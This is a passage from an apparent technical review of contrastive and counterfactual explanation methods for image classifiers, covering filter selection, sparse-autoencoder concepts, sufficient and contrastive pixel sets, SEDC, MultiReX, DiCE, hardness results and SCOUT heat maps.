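Ordinary networks have no unit for "bar" or "foot", so researchers have to choose which internal units to compare. Tariq and colleagues chose filters, the sets of weights that a convolutional network applies across the picture. Each filter responds wherever a certain pattern appears. The team trained VGG-16, a standard photograph classifier, on the Caltech-UCSD Birds collection of 200 species, and it labelled 69.5% of the test pictures correctly. Its last convolutional layer has 512 filters. The network averages each filter's activation over the whole picture, and every class score is a weighted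 sum of those 512 averages.

For a given class, Tariq and colleagues trained a small helper network that selects which filters to leave on and switches off the rest. They trained it to keep the picture in the class, leave few filters on, and choose filters that add a lot to the class score. The filters left on are the "minimum correct" ones. Another helper network adds positive amounts to as few activations as possible until the label changes to a chosen contrast class. The filters it raises are the "minimum incorrect" ones.

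The network labelled one photograph a red-winged blackbird with 99.9% probability, and 13 filters were enough to keep the probability at 99.8%. Two of the most active filters responded to the red spot on the wing. To change the label to "bronzed cowbird", the other helper raised filters that respond to a cowbird's red eye and the bluish tinge of its wings. It also selected a filter for the black neck, but Tariq and colleagues point out that both species have a black neck, so this filter can do little to distinguish them.

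They then painted the cowbird's features into the photograph. Recolouring the eye did not change the network's label, but adding a bluish patch to the wing did. The new label's probability was 53% with the wing patch alone and 82% with both edits. An earlier benchmark, which uses annotated photographs to identify the parts that distinguish each pair of species, lists only the eyes for this pair, not the wing. Although this is a single photograph, it shows how the features that distinguish two classes in annotated data can differ from those that distinguish them for a network.

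The minimum correct filters need more careful interpretation. They are sufficient once the helper has switched off all the other filters, which also removes the evidence for rival classes. According to Tariq and colleagues' figures, the helper could get 99.1% of the test pictures labelled as red-winged blackbirds by leaving an average of 16 filters on, although only 30 of the 5,794 pictures show that bird. It seems that almost any bird activates the blackbird filters enough to be classified as a blackbird when the evidence for other classes is removed.

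A better test of uniqueness is to disable the filters the network relies on to recognise a class and see which classes it then recognises less well. Tariq and colleagues collected the minimum correct filters for all test pictures of a species, disabled them, and measured how many pictures of that species the network still recognised. For comparison, they also disabled filters at random.

| Species | Recognised before | Its own filters off | Random filters off | Accuracy on all species, own filters off | Number of own filters |
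|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red-winged blackbird | 93.3% | 30.0% | 93.3% | 67.6% | 31 |
| American redstart | 80.0% | 23.3% | 76.7% | 66.0% | 33 |
| Myrtle warbler | 53.3% | 6.7% | 40.0% | 67.7% | 37 |
| Bronzed cowbird | 73.3% | 3.3% | 73.3% | 67.4% | 43 |
| Nelson's sharp-tailed sparrow | 53.3% | 0.0% | 56.7% | 67.7% | 44 |

The filters matter far more to one species than to most others, but they are not exclusive to it, although the paper concludes that they are. For the red-winged blackbird, accuracy over all species fell by 1.9 points, or about 110 pictures, of which only 19 were red-winged blackbirds. There are also too few filters for each species to have its own set. If each of the 200 species needs at least 31 of the 512 filters, the average filter has to serve about 12 species. Filter 147, for example, is among the most active for the red-winged blackbird, but it also appears in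 the explanation of a correctly recognised cowbird, where it responds to the head and beak.

The same method can reveal when a network relies on the background. The network labelled one red-winged blackbird a Myrtle warbler with 92% probability. The most active filter behind this mistake, number 504, responded mostly to the branches behind the bird, as it did in photographs of Myrtle warblers. The blackbird's wing spot was also orange, and when Tariq and colleagues made it red, the network labelled the picture correctly with 96% probability. The recolouring confirms the role of the spot. The evidence for the branches is weaker because it rests on where the filter is active, not on an edit that removes them.

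To make changes to a network's activations visible, Khan, Tariq and colleagues (2024), in *Faithful Counterfactual Visual Explanations (FCVE)*, train a decoder to rebuild photographs from the unaltered activations, and then give it the altered ones. Because the decoder was trained only on unaltered activations, part of what appears in the resulting picture may come from the decoder rather than from the change.

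### One list of concepts for all classes

Single filters, like single neurons, may have no recognisable meaning, so concept methods look for more meaningful units. Many of these methods list concepts separately for each class, which makes shared features hard to see. For example, researchers used CRAFT, one such method, to explain why a network confused basketball with volleyball. Both classes' lists included what looks like the same floor concept, but nothing linked the two entries.

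Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FaCT*, use a single list for all classes. They insert a sparse autoencoder into the network, which rewrites the activations at each position as a combination of a few concepts from a large dictionary. In the network that they used for the basketball example, the dictionary has 16,384 concepts, of which at most 16 can be active at any position. All later layers receive only this rewritten version. Those layers have no constant terms, and each acts as a weighted sum whose weights depend on the input. Every class score is therefore exactly the sum of the concepts' contributions:

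score of class c = contribution of concept 1 to c + contribution of concept 2 to c + …

In this method, the concepts' contributions add up to the score that the network uses, whereas most concept methods have to estimate how much a concept matters. Accuracy on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, drops by less than 3% compared with the same kind of network without the autoencoder. The method explains only networks built with the autoencoder, not arbitrary existing networks.

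Parchami-Araghi and colleagues applied it to a basketball picture that the network had labelled volleyball. Among the twelve concepts that contributed most to each score, four contributed to both: a ball, jerseys, a person in a sports shirt, and limbs. One other concept contributed only to volleyball and another only to basketball. The shared concepts explain why these two classes were the main candidates. The choice between them depended on the exclusive concepts and on any difference in how much each shared concept added to the two scores.

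The paper also offers a graded measure of how specific a concept is. Let p(l) be the fraction of a concept's total activation that falls on pictures with label l. The concept's entropy is

H = −Σ p(l) log p(l),

where the sum runs over all labels. A concept that is active for one class only has an entropy of 0. One that is equally active for two classes has an entropy of log 2, about 0.69, and one spread evenly over all 1,000 classes has an entropy of about 6.9. A "fox head" concept turned out to be exclusive to two classes, while "animal eyes", "fur" and "white shirt" were each active for many. Even in late layers, the concepts ranged widely from specific to general.

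Entropy measures where a concept is active but doesn't account for its effect on the class scores. A concept could be active in pictures of fifty dog breeds and raise the score of only one. It would be widely shared as measured by entropy, even though it is unique to one breed in the network's decisions. A concept's contributions to the class scores are therefore a better guide for explaining a classification.

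In the earlier layers that Parchami-Araghi and colleagues studied, a handful of concepts were active in every picture and contributed to every decision. Deleting them made accuracy collapse, so, like the toy stroke, they are necessary even though all classes share them. The researchers suspect that these concepts represent an average that the autoencoder needs to rebuild any picture, so they may carry little information about any particular class.

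Another uncertainty is that other dictionaries are possible. Autoencoders trained with different limits on the number of active concepts learned many, but not all, of the same concepts. A single "dog head" concept shared by several breeds in one dictionary could appear in another as several head concepts, each unique to one breed.

### Contrasting two classes directly

In *Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting*, Herdt and Otero Baguer (2025) first explain why a network predicts one class. They record the activations in a late layer for 500 images that the network assigns to the class. They keep the positions that raise the class score and reduce the result to four concepts, illustrating each with small crops from real photographs.

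To check the result, they stacked one crop for each concept into a single picture and gave it to the network. ResNet50, a common photograph classifier, put the stacked picture in the intended class for 99.6% of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. It still did so for 91.1% when they used only crops that it did not assign to that class individually. In one case, the network had labelled the four crops jack-o'-lantern, volleyball, volleyball and horizontal bar, but it labelled the combination basketball with 96% confidence. A numbered jersey and feet on a hall floor were enough for 87% confidence. The network did not label any of these crops basketball individually, so a combination of features that other classes also have can set a class apart.

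Similar classes need a different approach. Alaskan malamutes and Siberian huskies look much alike, and the concepts for both breeds were mostly dog faces. When Herdt and Otero Baguer gave the four malamute concepts to a version of ResNet50 trained to resist adversarial attacks, it assigned a probability of 0.42 to husky and 0.26 to malamute. They therefore trained a simple linear classifier to separate the activations typical of the two breeds, kept those on the malamute side, and extracted four new concepts from them. For the resulting picture, the network's probability for malamute was 0.81.

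Only one of the four new concepts showed a dog's head, and three showed grass. Grass is not a trait of malamutes, so the network seems to have learned a feature that was unique to the breed in the photographs. Herdt and Otero Baguer tested this by pasting patches into the lower right corner of 128 husky pictures. The table gives the average probabilities.

| Patch | Husky | Malamute |
|---|---|---|
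| None | 0.165 | 0.080 |
| Black | 0.143 | 0.071 |
| Grass | 0.117 | 0.100 |
| Tail concept | 0.162 | 0.155 |
| Dog's head concept | 0.444 | 0.325 |

Grass lowered the average husky probability and raised the average malamute probability, while a black patch of the same size lowered both. This supports the suspicion of a bias, although a modest one, since husky stayed ahead on average. Surprisingly, the dog's head raised both probabilities, even though the method had selected it to separate malamutes from huskies. Husky gained more in absolute terms, but malamute rose from about half the husky figure to almost three quarters. This is roughly what one would expect from a mostly shared feature with a slightly larger weight for malamute. The head strengthens both breeds against the other 998 classes, which a list of "separating concepts" does not show.

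Another weakness of their method is that the linear classifier is not part of the network. It finds a direction that separates two groups of activations, but the network's own final weights might hardly use that direction. Herdt and Otero Baguer checked this by shifting the activations of a picture from one class along the direction towards another. They started from each of the 1,000 classes, with ten random targets, and tried ten sizes of shift. At the best size, the average probability of the target class rose from 0.000 to 0.995 in the layer just before the scores, but reached only 0.375 in an earlier layer. The direction in the later layer therefore does affect the network's decision. However, random pairs of classes are usually much easier to tell apart than two similar breeds, and there may be no real picture that produces the shifted activations.

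### Separating the features of two datasets

*Counterfactual Contrastive Analysis* (He and Gori, 2026) does not use a classifier. It takes two sets of images, such as healthy brain scans and scans with tumours, and learns to split each image into two factors. The common factor should hold what both sets contain, such as ordinary anatomy, and the salient factor what only one contains, such as the tumour. To make a counterfactual, the method keeps an image's common factor and replaces its salient factor with that of an image from the other set.

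The split takes place in the latent space of StyleGAN2, a GAN for high-quality pictures. An encoder turns a picture into a latent code w, and separate networks compute a common part c and a salient part s whose sum should restore w. For a picture x from one set and a picture y from the other, the generator G then produces

x with the salient features of y = G(c of x + s of y).

Requiring the common and salient parts to add up to w is not enough to make the split meaningful, because the common part could hold everything. He and Gori therefore train two opponent networks on the common part, one to predict which dataset a picture came from and the other to predict the salient part. They train the networks that make the split so that both predictions fail. On the brain scans, a test classifier gave the swapped pictures the intended label only 53.5% of the time without the opponents, 63.8% with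 the dataset opponent, and 93.9% with both. Another step then sharpens the details.

Earlier work usually assumed that only one dataset has features of its own. That assumption suits a comparison of healthy and diseased scans, but not of two different diseases. He and Gori compared the assumptions on retinal scans of diabetic macular edema and drusen, using 7,000 images for training and 2,000 for testing. Before sharpening, swaps produced the intended label 62.7% of the time with a salient factor for only one condition, and 87.6% of the time with one for each. With a salient factor for each condition, a simple classifier could identify the condition from the common factor only 54% of the time, close to chance, but from the salient factors 97 to 98% of the time.

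He and Gori also compared their brain-scan counterfactuals with those from ACE, Jeanneret and colleagues' method, which uses the classifier to help search for a counterfactual. He and Gori's images were closer to real scans on a standard measure of realism, and each took 0.25 seconds to produce, against about 21 for ACE. Adding a tumour changed the label in 95.3% of cases, against 97.7% for ACE, and removing one did so in 91.4%, against 89.5%. But their edits changed the pixels between four and seven times as much as ACE's on average. A swap replaces everything that distinguishes the datasets, even when a smaller change would be enough to change the label.

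He and Gori present independence from the classifier as an advantage, because a biased classifier cannot distort the counterfactuals. But it is a disadvantage for explaining the classifier, since bias is one of the main things an explanation should reveal. The method would produce the same pictures for a classifier that uses tumours and for one that uses some other difference between the two sets of scans. If every tumour scan also carried a faint mark from the scanner, the mark would be unique to those scans, so a good split would put it in the salient factor and a swap would add tumour and mark together. A classifier that used only the tumour and one that used only the mark would both change their answers, and the picture would not reveal this difference between them. He and Gori also acknowledge that, without strong assumptions, the data do not determine a single correct split and the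 method cannot establish causes.

A swap that changes the test classifier's label shows that the classifier responds to something in the salient factor, but not what it responds to. In the 4.7% of cases where adding a tumour did not change the label, the generator may have drawn a poor tumour or the classifier may have missed a good one. To find out which, researchers would have to change the parts of the salient factor one at a time and run the classifier on each result.

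## Explanations defined as sets of features and sets of images

Testing features one at a time misses classifications that depend on a combination of features. The hiring model described earlier rejects only applicants who want both part-time work and at least $5,000 a month. A woman who applies for full-time work at less than $5,000 would still get the job if she either switched to part-time work or asked for at least $5,000. She would be rejected only if she did both, so an explanation of her result has to name the two features together.

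Researchers define an explanation set in two ways. One is a set of features of the query, such as a few pixels or segments, that together can change the class or keep it fixed. The other is a set of changed images that all explain the same query.

### Sets that can change the class and sets that fix it

Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020), in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*, define two kinds of feature set. For a classifier h and a query x:

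- A set C is contrastive if some input x′ that agrees with x on every feature outside C has h(x′) ≠ h(x).
- A set S is sufficient if every input x′ that agrees with x on every feature in S has h(x′) = h(x).

Both must also be minimal, which means that leaving out any feature destroys the property.

The toy query, a 7 with v = 1, b = 0.9 and f = 0, has two contrastive sets, {b} and {v}, because deleting either the bar or the stroke changes the class. Its only sufficient set is {v, b}. While the stroke and the bar keep their values, the score for 7 stays at 5.6 and the score for 1 cannot rise above 5, however long the foot is. Neither feature is sufficient alone, because deleting the other would change the class. The foot is free to vary and belongs to neither kind of set.

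Every sufficient set shares at least one feature with every contrastive set. If a sufficient set and a contrastive set had no feature in common, some change to the contrastive set would alter the class without touching the sufficient set. This is impossible, because the sufficient set fixes the class whatever values the other features take. Conversely, if a set shares a feature with every contrastive set, the features outside it contain no complete contrastive set, so changing them cannot alter the class. The sufficient sets are therefore the minimal sets that "hit" (share a feature with) every contrastive set, and the contrastive sets are the minimal sets that hit every sufficient set. Ignatiev and colleagues derived this duality from Reiter's work in the 1980s on diagnosing faults. In the hiring model, full-time work and the lower salary are each sufficient alone, so the only contrastive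 set has to contain both.

The duality also helps to check whether a list of sets is complete. One example in the 2020 paper is a small decision tree that predicts whether a user will read or skip a text. The user skips every long text and any short follow-up by an unknown author. For a short, new text by a known author, the paper gives {length, new or follow-up} as the only sufficient set. This omits {length, author}, which hits both contrastive sets, {length} and {new or follow-up, author}, and is sufficient because the user reads any short text by a known author.

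A contrastive set shows only that some change to its features would alter the class. The set {b} is contrastive, yet fading the bar to 0.3 leaves a 7. Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026), in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, therefore add the new values and a list of other features that have to stay as they are, which together guarantee the new class whatever values the remaining features take. In the toy query, for example, if the bar is faded to 0.2 and the stroke is kept, the image is classified as a 1 with or without a foot. They tested the method on 3,755 predictions from 21 tabular datasets with 7 to 60 features. For small neural networks, the median number of features to change was one, but the median number to hold fixed was 17.

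### Switched off or free to vary

It is infeasible to test every combination of values for the pixels outside a chosen set. If there were 700 such pixels and each could only be black or white, there would be 2⁷⁰⁰ images to classify. Methods for images therefore usually classify only one, in which the chosen pixels are kept and all the others are given a fixed masking value such as black, and check whether the label stays the same. This is a much weaker test than letting the other pixels vary.

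The two tests give different results for a toy 7 whose bar is at 0.7. With the stroke and the bar fixed and the foot switched off, the score for 7 is 4.8 and the score for 1 is 3. With a full foot, the score for 1 rises to 5 and the prediction becomes 1. So {v, b} is sufficient if the foot is off, but not if the foot can vary. In the latter case, {f} is a third contrastive set, and the only sufficient set consists of all three features.

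Published definitions sometimes conflate the tests. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) requires the class to stay the same however the missing features are filled in. Artelt and colleagues describe the same requirement in words, but their formula checks only the input with the missing features set to their switched-off value.

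The difference matters for real networks. *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification* (Kelly and Chockler, 2025) describes a small set of pixels that ResNet50 labelled "ladybug" when everything else in the photograph was masked. Restoring a few more pixels (the paper gives both 10 and 20 as the number) changed the label to "adolescent newt", and restoring the whole photograph changed it back to "ladybug". A set of pixels that is enough for a label when everything else is masked may therefore not be enough when a few more pixels are visible.

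This also weakens the duality between sufficient and necessary sets. Kelly and Chockler define a necessary set as pixels whose masking changes the label while the rest of the picture stays visible. They call a classifier monotonic if restoring more of the picture never removes the original label. For monotonic classifiers, they prove that every set that is sufficient with all other pixels masked overlaps every necessary set. The ladybug example shows that image classifiers are not monotonic, and for them the proof requires sets that remain sufficient under many different maskings.

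*I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* (2025) points out that a network can keep its label when everything but the sufficient pixels is masked, yet be very unsure of it. For one photograph of a washbasin, ResNet50 gave the label a probability of 0.60 on the whole image but only 0.04 on the sufficient pixels. The label still ranked first among 1,000 classes because masking had also removed evidence for the other classes. Tariq and colleagues' blackbird filters raised the same problem. Across three networks, Kelly and Chockler's tool ReX needed about 4% of the image on average to reproduce the label, but about 53% for a set of pixels that was sufficient and necessary and also reproduced the original confidence. The smaller set therefore usually leaves out much of what determines the network's confidence in the whole picture.

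### Sufficient sets as semifactuals

Artelt and colleagues list the smallest sufficient set as one way to define a semifactual. If {v, b} is sufficient, then "even if everything except the stroke and the bar were different, this would still be a 7" is true. When the other features are free to vary, a sufficient set implies a semifactual for every possible change to them, whereas a single changed picture gives only one.

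But this usage loses much of what makes a semifactual informative. Like a pertinent positive, a sufficient set consists of the features that stay the same, so a white speck in the corner and a full foot count equally if both change only free pixels.

The sufficient set also leaves out every semifactual that changes one of its members. Fading the toy bar to 0.3 gives a 7 close to the boundary, but the bar belongs to {v, b}, so the set doesn't cover this picture. The farthest 7 is left out too, because its stroke and bar are both changed. For yes-or-no features, the two definitions are linked, because flipping all the free features gives a semifactual. The farthest semifactual therefore changes at least as many features as the smallest sufficient set leaves free, but it may change more.

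### Removing segments until the label changes

In *Explainable Image Classification with Evidence Counterfactual* (2020), Vermeire and Martens introduce SEDC, a method that looks for a contrastive set of image segments. It adapts an earlier method that removed words from a document until its classification changed. An SEDC explanation is a set E of segments such that removing all of E changes the class, while removing only some of E does not. The search needs nothing from the classifier except its scores:

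1. Divide the picture into segments, for example by grouping neighbouring pixels of similar colour.
2. Remove each segment in turn, by filling it with other pixel values, and classify the result.
3. If no removal changes the class, take the removal that lowered the score of the original class the most, and combine it with each of the other segments in turn.
4. Keep expanding whichever untried combination has lowered the score the most, even if it is smaller than the last one. Stop when an expansion changes the class.
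5. If several combinations of that size change the class, choose the one that lowers the original score the most.
6. As an optional check, remove every smaller part of the chosen set to see whether it would have been enough.

On the toy query, deleting either the bar or the stroke changes the class in the first round. Deleting the bar lowers the score for 7 by 3.6, while deleting the stroke lowers it by 2, so SEDC returns only the bar.

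Vermeire and Martens applied SEDC to MobileNet V2, a photograph classifier with 1,001 classes. One picture of a chihuahua had 37 segments. After SEDC replaced two segments near the nose with the average colour of the picture, the network labelled it a French bulldog. The two breeds have similar eyes, so the eyes help less in telling them apart than a person might expect. Finding a pair takes at least 73 classifications, 37 for the single segments and 36 for the pairs that contain the best single segment. The search does not try all 666 pairs, so it can miss a better pair.

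The final check matters because the effects of removing individual segments on a neural network's scores don't simply add up. In a test on 100 pictures of cats, the check found a smaller set in two cases and confirmed that the set was irreducible in 96. It ran out of time on the other two, whose sets had 16 and 23 segments. The larger set had more than eight million subsets to test.

A variant, SEDC-T, keeps removing segments until the network predicts a chosen contrast class. This makes it useful for explaining why the network did not give a picture its correct label. Vermeire and Martens took 29,275 ImageNet pictures with 20 different labels and selected 2,121 from the most common misclassifications of each label. With 15 seconds per picture, SEDC-T reached the correct class for 1,831 of them, or 86%. For example, it corrected the classification of a beacon as a missile by removing clouds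 that resembled an exhaust plume. Many failures came from pictures to which two labels applied. A computer mouse on a desk may be so small in the photograph that the network keeps predicting "desk" until almost everything else has been removed, and in one case removing everything except the mouse was still not enough. The 86% measures how often the search reached its target, so it does not establish that the removed segments caused each error.

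SEDC has an advantage over methods that only rank segments by importance. LIME and SHAP, two widely used examples, estimate each segment's contribution by classifying many versions of a picture with random segments switched off. On the 100 cat pictures, Vermeire and Martens removed as many of the top-ranked segments as SEDC had needed to change the class. This changed the class in 48.7% of cases for LIME and 61.9% for SHAP. SEDC scores 100% by design, so the comparison mainly shows that segments that support a class are often not enough to decide between it and other classes.

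### What fills the gap

Removing a segment from an image, unlike removing a word from a document, leaves a hole that must be filled with some colour. Black is a poor choice for dark images, because filling a black region with black changes nothing. In MNIST digits, which are white on black, black filling can delete the top bar of a 7 but can never show that the absence of a foot matters. Vermeire and Martens suggest blurring when fine detail determines the class and averaging when shapes and edges do.

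The filling can also affect the classification. A grey patch over a dog's nose does not occur in ordinary photographs, and the patch may be partly responsible for the new label. There is little evidence on how much this matters. When Vermeire and Martens tried random pixels and blurring on the chihuahua, the nose remained part of the explanation each time, but this was one picture. *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers* (Chockler, Kelly and Kroening, 2024) cites earlier work in which the masking colour had almost no effect on sufficient sets. That finding may not apply to SEDC, which fills in only a few parts of the picture, whereas testing a sufficient set masks nearly all of it.

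### One image, several sufficient sets

MultiReX, a tool built by Chockler and colleagues, searches a single image for several sufficient sets that share no pixels. It uses the switched-off test and requires the original label to be the classifier's top prediction.

MultiReX first ranks the pixels by responsibility. A pixel's responsibility is 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other pixels that must be masked before masking this one changes the label. Responsibility is therefore 1 if masking the pixel alone changes the label, and ½ if one other pixel must be masked first. Computing this exactly is infeasible, so the tool masks combinations of large blocks, subdivides the blocks that affect the label, and repeats the process from different random divisions. This produces a responsibility landscape in which separate peaks suggest separate explanations.

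The tool then places a circular window at a random position and masks everything outside it. If the label is wrong, the window grows a few times, then returns to its original size and moves to a new position, which is more likely to be in an area of high responsibility. Once the label is right, the tool removes pixels that are not needed for that label. It runs ten searches by default and discards sets until the remaining ones do not overlap.

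Chockler and colleagues ran MultiReX on 3,923 ImageNet photographs with VGG19, a standard image classifier. It found at least two disjoint sufficient sets for 96% of the photographs. It found exactly two for 2,707 of them and more than five for only 12. An earlier tool that searches a fixed grid of 7 × 7 squares found several sets for only 11% of the photographs under the same requirement.

One photograph that VGG19 labelled "tennis racket" had two sufficient sets, one showing part of the racket and the other the player's shorts. A tool that reported only the first would have given a reassuring explanation and missed that the shorts alone can produce the label. MultiReX tested the shorts only against a masked background, so another test is needed to find out whether VGG19 would still give the label if the racket were painted over in the full scene. The label would be certain to survive that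 change if the shorts fixed it whatever the other pixels were, in which case every contrastive set would have to include part of the shorts.

The number of sufficient sets can be enormous. Suppose a classifier checks whether at least half the pixels are green, and the picture is entirely green. With four pixels, any two of them form a sufficient set, so there are six. With 784 pixels, there are more than 10²³⁴. Most of these sets would look alike, and even sets with no pixels in common can look alike. Chockler and colleagues cut a picture of a dog into thin horizontal strips, then made one image from the odd strips and another from the even ones. People see the same dog in both. MultiReX therefore works with blocks of neighbouring pixels large enough for a person to notice.

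*Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) uses sufficient sets of this kind as material for building changed medical images.

### Sets of alternative images

A single counterfactual can mislead even when it is correct. The toy 7 would be a 1 with its bar at 0.2, but it would also be a 1 with its bar at 0.7 and a full foot, and a 0 with no stroke. Somebody who sees only the first counterfactual may wrongly conclude that only the bar matters.

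The nearest counterfactual is often not unique, so the classifier alone does not determine which one a method returns. For classifiers that combine many decision trees, Ignatiev and colleagues (2026) counted the counterfactuals that changed the fewest possible features, treating inputs as the same if no tree distinguished them. Among the 3,327 predictions for which the count finished within five minutes, the median number of nearest counterfactuals was 19 and the maximum was 17,697.

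DiCE, which Mothilal, Sharma and Tan introduced in 2020, searches for several counterfactuals at once and rewards them for differing from one another. For k counterfactuals c₁ to cₖ, it

minimises (average loss) + λ₁ × (average distance from the query) − λ₂ × det(K).

The loss has the same role as in Wachter and colleagues' formula, and λ₁ and λ₂ set the weight of closeness and diversity. K is a table of similarities with entries

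Kᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + distance between cᵢ and cⱼ).

The determinant of K, det(K), is zero when two of the counterfactuals coincide and approaches 1 when all of them are far apart. For two counterfactuals at distance d, it equals 1 − 1/(1 + d)².

Suppose that the first counterfactual for the toy 7 fades the bar to 0.2. If the second has the bar at 0.1, it is only 0.1 away from the first in L1 distance, and the determinant is 0.17. If the second instead has the bar at 0.7 and a full foot, it is 1.5 away, and the determinant is 0.84. This latter pair shows that the foot can matter, but it is also farther from the query, because the version with the foot is 1.2 away and the one with the bar at 0.1 is only 0.8 away. Which pair scores better depends on the weights λ₁ and λ₂, which the classifier does not determine.

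DiCE was designed for tabular data, and its diversity term would work badly on raw pixels. With L1 distance, two copies of an MNIST digit that differ by an invisible 0.01 per pixel would have a determinant of 0.99. A useful diversity measure for images needs a distance based on things people notice, such as concepts or large regions.

Varying the contrast class is a simpler way to obtain several different explanations of the same image. Vermeire and Martens did this with a photograph labelled "military uniform". For the contrast class "suit", SEDC-T removed the name tag, medal ribbons and buttons. For "bow tie", it removed the ribbons and a button but left the bow tie in place. With no contrast class specified, the explanation included the person's neck and the label became "mask".

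### How hard it is to find the smallest change

Many papers describe their counterfactuals as minimal, but how hard the smallest change is to find depends on the classifier. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. For an NP-complete problem, a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, but nobody knows how to find one in polynomial time, and most researchers believe it is impossible. Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are probably harder still, since even checking a proposed solution seems to take more than polynomial time.

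The table combines results from Artelt and colleagues and from Alfano and colleagues. The results are for yes-or-no features, with distance measured as the number of features changed. A decision diagram is a decision tree whose branches may rejoin, and a ReLU network is a neural network that uses the ReLU function described earlier.

| Classifier | Nearest counterfactual | Farthest semifactual | Smallest sufficient set |
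|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Polynomial | Polynomial | Polynomial |
| Decision diagram | Polynomial | Polynomial | NP-complete |
| ReLU network | NP-complete | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |

For a weighted sum with two classes, flipping a feature changes the predicted class's lead by an amount that does not depend on the other features. An algorithm can therefore flip features in order of how much they reduce the lead, until the lead is gone. For a decision tree, an algorithm can count how many of the query's features would have to change to reach each leaf with a different class, and choose the lowest count. *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (2021) also gives a polynomial-time method for finding all the contrastive sets of a tree, which is not possible in general for its sufficient sets. Artelt and colleagues list finding a tree's smallest sufficient set as a polynomial problem,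 but that entry probably refers to irreducible sets, which need not be the smallest.

A ReLU network has no such shortcut, because its neurons can encode arbitrary logical conditions. Artelt and colleagues prove that even approximating the best counterfactual is intractable in the worst case. Unless P = NP, which few researchers believe, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a result within even an exponentially large factor of the optimum. The theorem applies to Wachter and colleagues' combined objective of loss plus cost, and covers networks with a single hidden layer, sums of decision trees, and classifiers that use the nearest stored examples.

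The proof encodes 3-SAT, a logic problem, as a network. A 3-SAT problem consists of clauses such as "x₁ is false, or x₂ is true, or x₃ is false", and the task is to find values that satisfy them all. The network has a neuron for each clause that outputs 0 if the input satisfies the clause and a large number M otherwise, along with neurons that penalise contradictory inputs. The desired output is 0. Suppose that changing the input adds at most 10 to the objective, and that an algorithm guarantees a result within 1,000 times the minimum. If M is 101, an input that violates a clause has a squared error of at least 101² = 10,201. If the problem has a solution, the minimum is at most 10, so the algorithm must return an input with an objective of at most 10,000, which must be a solution. The algorithm would therefore solve every 3-SAT problem, and 3-SAT is NP-complete. The same argument applies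 to weaker guarantees if M is larger.

In this construction, it is hard to find any input with the desired output, no matter how distant. That is rarely a problem for image classifiers, since any photograph that the network assigns to the contrast class will do. An older theorem by Weng and colleagues (2018), which Artelt and colleagues cite, is more directly about distance. For ReLU networks with n neurons, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a counterfactual whose L1 distance from the original input is less than roughly ln n times the smallest possible, again unless P = NP. For 1,000 neurons, that factor is about 7.

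All of these are worst-case results, and a trained network may not be as hard to explain as the worst case. The new theorems also assume yes-or-no inputs, while Artelt and colleagues describe continuous features as largely unexplored. Exact methods work on small networks. In the 2026 tests by Ignatiev and colleagues, finding an irreducible contrastive set and the features to hold fixed took 0.31 seconds on average. Those networks had at most 1,121 weights and constants, whereas photograph classifiers have millions.

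Even an exact irreducible set is not necessarily the smallest. On the same small networks, DiCE found a counterfactual that changed fewer features than the irreducible set in about a fifth of cases. The gradient search of Wachter and colleagues changed about 20 features on average, while irreducible sets for the same predictions had about two. If a paper calls a change to a photograph minimal, it usually means that a search found nothing smaller. The changed photograph shows that the change is enough to alter the label, but a search that stops at its first success has not ruled out every smaller change.

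## Finding and exchanging the regions that distinguish two classes

When changing an image, parts of a real photograph of the contrast class are better replacements than the flat patches of colour that SEDC often uses. To explain why a network labelled a bird as a cardinal rather than a summer tanager, a method can mark the region of the cardinal that distinguishes the two species and the corresponding region in a real photograph of a tanager. Some methods also swap the two regions and check whether the label changes.

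### Heat maps for two classes

The late layers of a convolutional network arrange their activations in a grid. Each cell holds a list of activations and corresponds roughly to a patch of the picture. An attribution map gives each cell a number for how much it contributes to a class. *SCOUT* (Wang and Vasconcelos, 2020) computes this number by multiplying each activation in the cell by the gradient of the class probability with respect to that activation, then adding up the products. In photographs of single birds, the high values in such a map often cover most of the bird, and the map looks much the same for two similar species.

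SCOUT therefore combines three maps. At each cell,

discriminant score = A(predicted class) × [max A(contrast class) − A(contrast class)] × A(confidence).

Here A is the attribution at that cell, and max A is the highest attribution for the contrast class at any cell. The middle factor is large where the contrast class has little support. The last factor measures how much the cell contributes to the classifier's confidence. Wang and Vasconcelos tried three measures of confidence: the highest class probability, how concentrated the probabilities are on a few classes, and the output of a separate network that predicts how easy each picture is to classify. The separate network gave the most accurate maps.

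SCOUT then repeats the calculation on a photograph of the contrast class, with the two classes swapped, and shows the highest-scoring region of each photograph. For the cardinal and the tanager, both regions lie mostly on the head.

In a weighted sum, the choice between two classes depends on the difference between each region's contributions to their scores, which SCOUT's formula does not quite measure. Suppose a wing adds 3 to the cardinal's score and 2 to the tanager's, and no other region adds more to the tanager's. The wing favours the cardinal by 1, but its middle factor is zero, so SCOUT leaves it out. SCOUT also never classifies an altered picture, so it marks where the two classes seem to differ without showing that a change there would switch the label.

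### Regions that support both classes

A small change to the formula finds shared regions instead. In 2019, Wang and Vasconcelos, in *Deliberative Explanations*, had multiplied the attributions for two classes a and b by the attribution for difficulty, the opposite of confidence:

ambiguity score = A(a) × A(b) × A(difficulty).

The table applies both formulas to three cells. The numbers are invented, the values in each map range from 0 to 1, and difficulty is 1 minus confidence.

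| Cell | Cardinal | Tanager | Confidence | Discriminant score | Ambiguity score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 1 | 0.3 | 1 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Wing | 0.8 | 1 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.48 |
| Background | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A deliberative explanation is a list of ambiguous regions, each with the two classes it could belong to. Neither class has to be the network's prediction. In a photograph that a network labelled a pelagic cormorant, one region was ambiguous between the common raven and the white-necked raven, which both have black legs and a black, fan-shaped tail. Across the bird photographs, the ambiguous regions tended to coincide with attributes that annotators had recorded for both species in the pair.

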